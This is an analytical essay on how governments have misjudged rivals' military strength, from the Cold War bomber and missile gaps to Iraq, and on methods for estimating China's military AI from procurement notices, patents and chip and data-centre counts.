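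Economists at the CIA found better evidence about the factory in photographs of the aircraft. The Air Force assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. The tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was built, and the plant would not have had time to build the missing ones. It was therefore building in batches of five and making about half as many bombers as estimated. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Kaplan says the argument was still deadlocked when Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went up in October 1957. The agencies could then remove the predicted bombers from their estimates without admitting that they had misread Soviet aims, because they assumed that Moscow had switched to missiles.

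Secrecy also delayed the correction. When the CIA began to lower its figures in November 1956, it could not reveal that the new figures came from the U-2, and some members of Congress suspected the White House of understating the threat to save money.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, six weeks before it launched Sputnik. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, talked about them deceptively. In February 1959 he said that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact.

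The table compares American estimates with what the Soviet Union actually had. Most of the figures come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint.

| Soviet weapon | Date of US estimate | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 | Never more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
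| ICBM launchers | December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| ICBM launchers | February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| ICBM launchers | August 1960 | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) or 700 (Air Force) by mid-1963 | 91 |
| Medium bombers | 1954 to early 1957 | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | June 1961 | 275–300 by 1965–66 | 709 in 1964 |

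Analysts had no Soviet ICBM bases to count, so they estimated missile numbers from what they thought Moscow would want. The February 1960 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, acknowledges that its central judgement rested partly on calculations of how many missiles Soviet planners would need. The Air Force dissented because it believed Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", and it forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963.

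US agencies also disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. By April 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts asked American contractors what a force of 500 missiles would require, and concluded that it could take up to 500,000 construction workers. No one had seen construction on that scale, but the Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing it. Earlier, when Soviet ICBM tests paused in 1958, the CIA, Army and Navy inferred technical trouble, while the Air Force inferred that the missile was finished and being sent to the troops.

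The services' estimates of the Soviet missile force matched their budget interests. A large Soviet force would have justified a large American one, run by the Air Force and funded at the expense of the Army and Navy. Contractors also stood to gain from high estimates. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests.

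To show that the missiles did not exist, the United States had to photograph nearly every place where they might be. The U-2 could not do this. According to a CIA history (1992), President Eisenhower halted flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956. He complained that Soviet radar had detected most of them, despite assurances that it probably wouldn't, and feared that the world would see them as provocative. He later allowed more, but stopped them again for 16 months at the height of the missile scare. The flights ended in May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down a U-2.

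In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite, which dropped its film back to earth in a capsule, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Satellite pictures from that summer showed that many suspected sites held no missiles or were barely under construction. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and claimed a firmer basis than any earlier estimate. The Soviet Union had found its first ICBM too cumbersome, so it deployed only four and waited for a smaller model.

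By then the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. It still went on to deploy 1,000 of the newer Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the deployment, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The build-up supports this argument, because it continued after the estimates had been corrected.

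The bluff did the Soviet Union little good. Garthoff traces the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended when Moscow backed down, to Soviet nuclear weakness. The Soviet Union later built a huge missile force, reaching 1,450 missiles in 1971, five years later than the Air Force had forecast. This buildup fits the spiral model, although Moscow might have built those missiles anyway.

### What the same analysts undercounted

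The last two rows of the table are much less well known than the rest. While American analysts were overestimating the number of Soviet ICBMs, they missed more than half of the shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying against Europe and Asia. Garthoff blames their habit of assuming that the Soviet Union had the same priorities as the United States. Americans worried most about weapons that could cross an ocean and treated everything else as peripheral, but Soviet planners faced American bombers and missiles based nearby in Europe.

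Khrushchev also told the truth at times. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 people, when the official American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA asked each US military service to justify its part of the total, and in many cases the services could not. By May the agencies had agreed that his figure was "substantially correct". Re-examining weak evidence that nobody had challenged was enough to correct the mistake, without new photographs or spies.

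### The German bomb

In their review of false races for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl compare the missile gap with the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb. The American Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 120,000 people at its peak. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much. Its experts had told the government that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials for other weapons.

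An American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos corrected the overestimate of Germany's atomic bomb programme. It followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 it found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that the German work was still at an early stage. In April 1945 it reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. British intelligence had doubted for some time that Germany had a large programme, but the Americans wanted proof. The Manhattan Project continued after they got it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left in late 1944, was one of very few to leave because the original reason for the project had gone.

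The scientists who started the race for an atomic bomb had good reasons. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and its army was funding uranium research by 1939. If Germany had been close to a bomb and the United States had done nothing, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs in the world. Belfield and Ruhl accept these reasons but criticise the intelligence. They argue that with a better picture of the German programme, the United States could have delayed the nuclear age and spent the Manhattan Project's budget, which took 0.4% of national output in 1944, on other weapons. The Soviet Union, which stole American designs, would also have needed longer to build a bomb.

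That argument is less convincing for 1942 than for 1944. Spies could hardly have shown in 1942 that Germany would never change its mind, and a single decision by Hitler could have made a reassuring report worthless. By the end of 1944 the United States knew the truth about Germany, but it was still at war with Japan and had nearly finished the bomb.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

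The next scare was about computers. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of machines that would reason by logic, converse in ordinary language and draw on large stores of expert knowledge. The ministry had been open about its plans, announcing them at an international conference in Tokyo and inviting foreign researchers to take part. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read 1983 book that Japan could take over the computer industry.

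In 1983 the Pentagon's DARPA started the Strategic Computing programme to build a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help admirals manage a battle. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) puts the programme's scale at $1 billion over ten years and says that computer scientists called it unrealistic from the start. In an early demonstration in 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at less than walking pace.

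Japan's project cost about $400 million and finished on time in 1992. Its researchers built working computers with hundreds of processors, but these fell far short of conversing and reasoning like experts. Ordinary commercial computers had meanwhile become fast enough that few customers wanted specialised ones. Japan offered the project's software free to anyone. The American programme also missed its main targets. Ciocca and colleagues write that the Pentagon regarded it as a failure, and they link it to the "AI winter" that followed, when funders abandoned even promising research. The collapse of the market for specialised AI computers in the late 1980s also contributed.

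The error lasted about as long as the projects did, and it ended when researchers published their results and customers stayed away. Espionage would have helped very little, because the Japanese themselves did not know whether their approach would work. Governments needed a sound judgement of what was technically possible. Computers now do much of what the Fifth Generation promised, but mostly by learning from data instead of following rules written by experts.

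The American programme was only partly a response to Japan. DARPA managers already wanted a large computing effort, and the Japanese threat helped them sell it to Congress. The money was not all wasted. DARPA's AI research led to DART, a planning tool that the US military used to schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War. By DARPA's own later estimate, DART saved enough to repay 30 years of the agency's AI spending.

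### A deception plan in an American missile test

On 10 June 1984 a US Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space over the Pacific, after three failed attempts in 1983. The success made President Reagan's plan for a missile shield look more practical. In August 1993 the New York Times, citing four former officials, reported that the Army had rigged the test to fool the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. It said the target had carried a beacon to guide the interceptor in.

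In July 1994, after examining the records, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Army had planned a deception. If the interceptor flew close to the target without hitting it, the Army would set off an explosive on the target so that Soviet observers would see what looked like a hit. The early interceptors missed by too much for this to work, and the Army dropped the plan before the fourth test. The auditors found no evidence that the fourth test was faked. The data indicated that the interceptor had found the target with its own heat sensor and hit it.

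The auditors also found that the Army had made the target easier to see by heating it and turning it side-on, which more than doubled its heat signature compared with the realistic target in the original design. They thought this was reasonable for an experiment and judged that officials had described the result fairly to Congress, although officials had not told Congress about the changes. The strongest accusation was wrong, but a foreign analyst with perfect tracking data could still have overrated the weapon, because the data would have shown a real collision but not how much help the interceptor had received.

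### The first Soviet atomic test

American intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the agencies judged that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave the same two dates.

The analysts knew that Soviet scientists were working on a bomb, but they underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could obtain uranium and how much its spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. Soviet statements did not help them. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb no longer existed, which implied that the Soviet Union had one. It did not have one yet, and it did not announce the bomb when it did.

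In 1947 the US Air Force became responsible for detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and it fitted weather aircraft with paper filters to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949, one of these aircraft returned from a routine patrol between Japan and Alaska with a filter far more radioactive than normal. Chemists found fresh fission products on it and worked out roughly when the explosion had taken place. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The filters worked because a nuclear explosion in the open air scatters debris that the testing country cannot retrieve, and winds carried it out of Soviet airspace.

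After underestimating Soviet capability, the analysts overestimated it. In an August 1950 memorandum, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had no stock of ready weapons that year.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for much longer. The March 1956 estimate, though badly wrong about bombers, had correctly reported Soviet research on anthrax, plague and two other diseases. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but soon afterwards it greatly expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

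Western governments had one large clue that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government suspected an accident with a weapon, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsiders could visit to check. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

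The Soviet Union kept the scale of its programme secret for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a far larger effort than Western agencies had imagined. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992. That year American and Russian scientists were able to work in Sverdlovsk, and they later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

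### Iraq in 1991 and in 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre to check the uranium that Iraq had declared. They had no right to search elsewhere, and most of the weapons programme was at other sites or in buildings they did not enter. When the air war began, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. UN inspectors later identified more than 20. A US Air Force study after the war concluded that Iraq had been closer to a bomb than planners had realised.

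Western intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. One reason was that Iraq had enriched uranium partly with large electromagnets, a method that the Manhattan Project had used and that Western experts considered obsolete. After Iraq's defeat, the UN gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With help from a defector and satellite pictures, they caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the magnets in June 1991. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for another four years.

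In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the March 2003 invasion, American and allied teams searched the country, questioned its scientists and read its files. They reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier and had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991.

The two Iraq errors are connected. Iraq had fooled the agencies once, so they later took a lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding things well, as Coe and Vaynman describe. A 2004 British official review led by Lord Butler noted a tendency to overreact to earlier mistakes. Here too there were dissenters. Specialists at the US Energy Department correctly thought that some aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for parts of uranium centrifuges, were for ordinary rockets.

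UN inspections had nearly settled the question of Iraq's banned weapons before the occupation finally did. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding any stockpiles. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

### What the cases can prove

These cases do not show how often governments misjudge a rival's strength, because historians choose the large mistakes. *On Accuracy*, an essay written with inside knowledge of the American estimates, points out that many judgements can never be checked, and mentions several wrong ones that no senior reader appears to have noticed. Correct forecasts attract even less attention. Between 1954 and early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about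 right, but they abandoned that forecast after Sputnik.

The cases also do not show that overestimates are more common than underestimates. Overestimates are easier to identify because they leave a record in budgets and speeches, while a successfully concealed programme may leave no evidence until someone defects. A reader who learned only about the missile gap would become too sceptical of reported threats, or too credulous if they learned only about Biopreparat.

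It is also hard to say how much money the errors wasted. Symington and the Air Force already wanted more bombers before the Moscow air display, and John F. Kennedy found the missile gap useful in his 1960 presidential campaign. Some of the spending would have happened without the errors, and some had other benefits. Sputnik led to new financial aid for American students, and Atlas and Titan missiles later carried astronauts into orbit.

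Aerial and satellite photographs corrected estimates of rivals' bombers and missiles, which are large and need runways or launch pads. The photographs revealed much less about weapons programmes inside ordinary-looking buildings. Accurate information about those programmes came from defectors, captured documents and inspectors who could choose which sites to visit. Military AI resembles these programmes more than it resembles bombers or missiles.

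## Procurement notices, patents and papers

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its purchasing documents, so foreign analysts can read them without a defector or a captured archive. When a PLA unit wants software or drones, it often posts a request for proposal (RFP), a public call for bids. It may later post an award notice, which names the winner and usually gives the price. The PLA publishes these documents partly because it wants bids from companies outside the state arms industry.

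That aim is part of a policy called military-civil fusion. From 1978 Chinese leaders encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Under it, the armed forces draw on civilian technology, and private firms and universities compete for defence work that once went almost entirely to state companies.

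### How analysts turn notices into an estimate

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used award notices to find out who sells AI to the PLA. Their study for CSET covers notices from January 2023 to December 2024, and the method has five steps:

1. Collect the notices, both for competitive contracts and for those that the PLA gave to a single supplier without competition.
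2. Filter for AI. The researchers searched for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm", then sorted the results with longer lists of words that might appear in a project's title. Separately, they had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, judge each notice. If the two methods disagreed, a person decided.
3. Extract the project title, the winner, the price and the losing bids with the same model. For a later study of RFPs, CSET also used it to translate the documents into English.
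4. Link subsidiaries to their parents, using company websites and business registers. This step reduced 439 suppliers with at least two contracts to 338.
5. Check a sample of the model's work by hand.

The results depend heavily on the filter. The researchers counted anything that might involve AI, hardware that might run it, and all collection, processing or labelling of data. Their list of AI words for titles includes "data", "software" and "server", so an ordinary database could qualify if the language model also classified it as AI-related. Their list of non-AI words could wrongly exclude AI purchases, because it includes the single character for "electricity", which is also the first character of the Chinese term for electronic warfare.

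Small error rates matter when most notices have nothing to do with AI. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 notices concern AI, and a filter keeps 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would keep 2,850 AI notices and 1,940 unrelated ones, so about 40% of the dataset would be irrelevant. McFaul and colleagues had people settle the disputed cases, which should help, but they do not give an error rate.

### Who supplies the PLA

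The study found 2,857 AI-related award notices and 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 organisations with two or more contracts and found that nearly three-quarters were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership. According to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun in The Diplomat, private firms are "doing most of the delivering". The prices in the notices suggest otherwise:

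| Type of supplier | Organisations | Value of contracts with a stated price | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | $242.9 million (63%) | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | $100.8 million (26%) | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but state companies won more than twice as much money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. A Jamestown Foundation analysis of tenders for DeepSeek's models supports Sun better, because it found that private companies won most of the contracts to install them.

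Nontraditional vendors may also have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, took large investments from two regional governments, and its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state institute. The nontraditional vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners of the buyer. McFaul and colleagues accept that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

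They also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, against 63% for state companies, and suggest that state companies face more competition than outsiders thought. The evidence is weak because the sample includes only organisations that won at least twice and each notice lists no more than three bidders, so every group was bound to have a high success rate.

The sums are small. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a price, totalling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The total is less than 0.1% of two years' Chinese military spending, if China spends at least $325 billion a year, as the DIA estimates. The PLA probably spends much more on AI than this, through secret contracts and within larger weapons programmes.

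The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. They left out January to April because some of the 2023 notices were missing. The stated value of the notices rose by 12.5%. The PLA may have bought more AI, or its officials may have started to describe ordinary software as intelligent.

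Award notices are more useful for identifying who works for the PLA. Beijing University of Technology, for example, won three contracts, including one for prototype hardware to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together, but it does not appear in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities with defence links. Notices can also support other evidence that a system is in service. Tengden won six AI-related contracts, and the PLA Rocket Force has flown the company's TB-001 combat drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The flights show that the Rocket Force has the drone, which the contracts alone could not.

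### What the PLA asked for

Requests for proposals (RFPs) describe the product in much more detail than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024, and focuses on those for command, surveillance, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

Many of the requests concerned American strengths. The PLA wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, predict underwater temperatures (which affect how sound travels) and work out the orbits of satellites. One RFP called for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another described a system for making deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) from a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, which the researchers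 connect with the PLA's doubts about its own officers.

Analysts can infer a military's aims from a single technical detail in a procurement notice. One PLA request for proposals on testing encryption mentioned MISTY, probably MISTY1, a cipher that the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

An RFP can also point to a weakness. A navy that could already find American submarines reliably would have less need to ask companies for help, although it might still want something better.

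Most of the RFPs had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think that many were trials from which the PLA expected little, so the 9,000 RFPs are mostly evidence of plans and early prototypes. Short deadlines could still help the PLA find out quickly what works. Many RFPs also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shut out new companies.

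The researchers chose not to count the RFPs by technique or military task because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so they thought counts could mislead. The Chinese word for "target", for instance, can mean something to attack or just an object for a sensor to detect, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI in it. They included such doubtful cases. Their decision not to count was reasonable, but it leaves their finding about American strengths resting on their own impression of where requests were concentrated.

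### Chinese models and American chips

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reported that the PLA was asking for commercial language models and the American chips to run them. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a closed network for practising hacking) that would work with DeepSeek's models. That August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths.

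The researchers found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which companies cannot sell to China without a US licence. It wanted to use them to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for research on radar and infrared signatures. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and are enough to run those models, but far too few to train a leading one. Another unit tried to rent computing time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia chips.

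The notices show that some PLA units want American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. Many other notices require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how much the PLA uses American chips. They argue for tighter export controls, and published their findings just before a House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject. Their evidence does not show how much worse the PLA would do with Chinese chips. In November 2026, a congressional commission reported that the PLA was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

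### Missing, false and vanished records

A request for software that recognises ships does not show that anyone built it, that it worked or that any crew uses it. Probasco and colleagues say the RFPs they studied do not show which projects the PLA adopted. An award notice is slightly stronger evidence because a named company has promised to deliver, but the notice still comes before delivery.

The public notices also exclude classified work, which probably covers many of the capabilities foreign governments most want to know about. The lack of a public request for an autonomous submarine, for example, is only weak evidence that China is not building one.

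Bidders sometimes lie. On 8 February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted false bidding materials. The company has 266 employees, clearance for secret projects, and some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek models. It also says Xi has reviewed its products three times. An analyst counting its contracts before February would have rated it among the PLA's stronger AI suppliers.

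Sun says such violations are common in PLA procurement because demand has outrun the supply of tested products. The ban shows that the PLA catches some offenders, but it does not show that the company's systems fail. Sun recommends that analysts look for repeat awards, defence-related hiring and verified deliveries instead of counting contracts. Looking for repeat awards is the weakest of these checks, since 100 Trust would have passed it.

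Outsiders can no longer check much of this work. The RFPs in the February 2026 study are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents, partly because they are sensitive. Readers have to trust its translations or contact the researchers. Beijing has also restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases, which analysts need for identifying owners and following up contracts.

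### Could a state plant misleading notices?

A state could easily post a false request for proposals. Foreign analysts would translate it, and a well-chosen one might lead a rival to spend money on defences it did not need, as in the selective disclosure Mahnken describes. The PLA has had time to learn that foreigners read its notices, because CSET published an earlier study of its AI purchases in October 2021.

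Faking everything that follows a real purchase would be much harder. Real companies submit bids, the winner hires people and records the income, and the unit later orders repairs or training. Two of the leading nontraditional vendors, the satellite-data company PIESAT and the drone maker JOUAV, trade on the Shanghai stock exchange, so faking a sale by either would also require false accounts. As in the earlier example with Bayes's rule, an analyst should ask how often a state without the weapon would leave the same trail. Such a state may quite often issue a lone RFP, but it would rarely leave a trail of an RFP followed by bids, an award, income and repairs.

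Most of the notices also look too mundane to be a deception. A planner who wanted to frighten the Pentagon would not bother to invent notices for number-plate readers and vehicle gates. But a careful planner could hide a few false notices among thousands of real ones, which would make the false ones more believable. The disappearance of the RFPs does not show whether they were genuine, because the PLA might have removed them for secrecy or because bidding had closed.

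Neither CSET study reports finding a planted notice. False or exaggerated notices meant to deceive Beijing are probably more common than ones meant to deceive Washington. China's leaders have made AI a military priority, so a unit has a reason to call its project intelligent, and a corrupt officer can hold a sham tender to reward a friend. Sun cites a database that records the removal of more than 100 senior officers, many in connection with corrupt procurement.

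### Zhipu and the PLA's cyber force

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published evidence about Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM language models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau is understood to handle electronic eavesdropping and cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

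The committees also cited an October 2024 notice in which the PLA asked for GLM models to run on a military office network. The notice shows that part of the PLA wanted Zhipu's product, but not that Zhipu helped the 1st Bureau hack anyone. The committees presented the visits separately from the purchasing records, and officers might make the same visits to buy office software, discuss hacking tools or look for recruits.

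The report had a political purpose. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, and the evidence on Zhipu takes up only a short annex. The Republican chairmen of the committees behind the report want Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the report, they compare the models to Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The chairmen therefore had a reason to choose evidence that supports a ban, though this doesn't disprove the visits. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have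 stronger evidence that the public cannot judge.

One of the report's notices shows how easily analysts could count a project twice. IANS describes a 10 July notice for a military cyber range with DeepSeek models that would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from the Anhui notice of March 2025. The PLA may have wanted two cyber ranges, or it may have advertised the same one twice.

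Other records can reveal a company's connections. *Bloomberg: Zhipu-Gründer arbeiteten an KI-Projekt* (Seyfferth, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. The security company Tesari used Chinese business registers to link Zhipu to a cloud provider that gets most of its chips from Nvidia. CNN could not confirm which chips Zhipu had used or whether it had obtained them legally, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*. Zhipu says it has bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023 and that its place on an American trade blacklist has no factual basis.

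### Patents, papers, job advertisements and budgets

Patents show what an organisation works on. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, holds patents on drone clusters and air-combat algorithms. Patent totals are a much less reliable measure of progress. A company that patents one invention in China, the United States and Europe holds three patents. China also grants "utility model" patents for minor improvements without a full examination, and for years its local governments paid inventors to file. JOUAV advertises more than 400 drone-related patents, but the total doesn't show how many are important or in use. Patent counts can also miss important work, because offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing and keep some military inventions secret.

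Scientific papers give more technical detail, and a specialist can sometimes repeat the experiment. Paper counts overstate progress when researchers split one result into several articles, or when analysts credit a joint paper in full to every university involved. Citation counts also rise when colleagues cite one another. Individual papers can mislead as well. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. This 3,600-fold difference in speed depends on their own estimate and does not show that the system's assessments were good.

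Job advertisements can show where an industry is growing. CSET has used them to identify Jiangsu and Guangdong as centres of Chinese AI research. But employers post the same vacancy on several sites, leave it up after filling it, or advertise only to collect applications. Some also write "AI" in advertisements for ordinary programming jobs. An advertisement for an engineer with security clearance and experience of drone guidance is more useful than many general ones.

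Budgets overstate AI spending when officials count a whole aircraft programme because one part uses image recognition, or relabel existing work as AI to attract money. Analysts can inflate the total further by adding a multi-year plan to the annual budgets that pay for it, or by treating planned spending as money already spent. China's published defence budget has no separate figure for AI, so foreign estimates depend heavily on what each analyst includes.

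These sources often describe the same work. A university that wins one PLA contract may publish a paper about it, patent the method and advertise for an engineer, so one project can raise four different counts. Analysts should look for this overlap when checking whether a project is real, but they must remove it before adding up the counts to estimate how much military AI China has.

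## Chips, data centres and agreed inspection

Chips are easier to count than contracts or patents, because one project can appear in several contracts or patents. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies design them, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a town. These chips largely determine a country's compute, the computing power it can use to train or run AI.

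Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, by the top speed of Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

### Counting chips as companies sell them

Nvidia must disclose its revenue to shareholders. The research group Epoch AI uses prices and executives' comments to investors to divide that revenue among Nvidia's products and estimate how many chips of each kind the company sold, as described in the *Methodology* for its chip-sales data. For Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, Epoch AI starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that each AI chip needs. Customs records help show where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes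 itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| How China gets the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
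| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low end of the range for the total matches the sum of the four low figures, and the high end matches the sum of the four high ones. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide. But the count also assumes that Chinese manufacturers' specifications are accurate and leaves out chips that have burned out. A colleague independently reached almost the same total by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models. The agreement is encouraging, though with errors this large some of it may be luck.

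A reader of the article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.8 million.

### From cooling fans to a training run

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres looks for three things in satellite pictures: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. Then it calculates:

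IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

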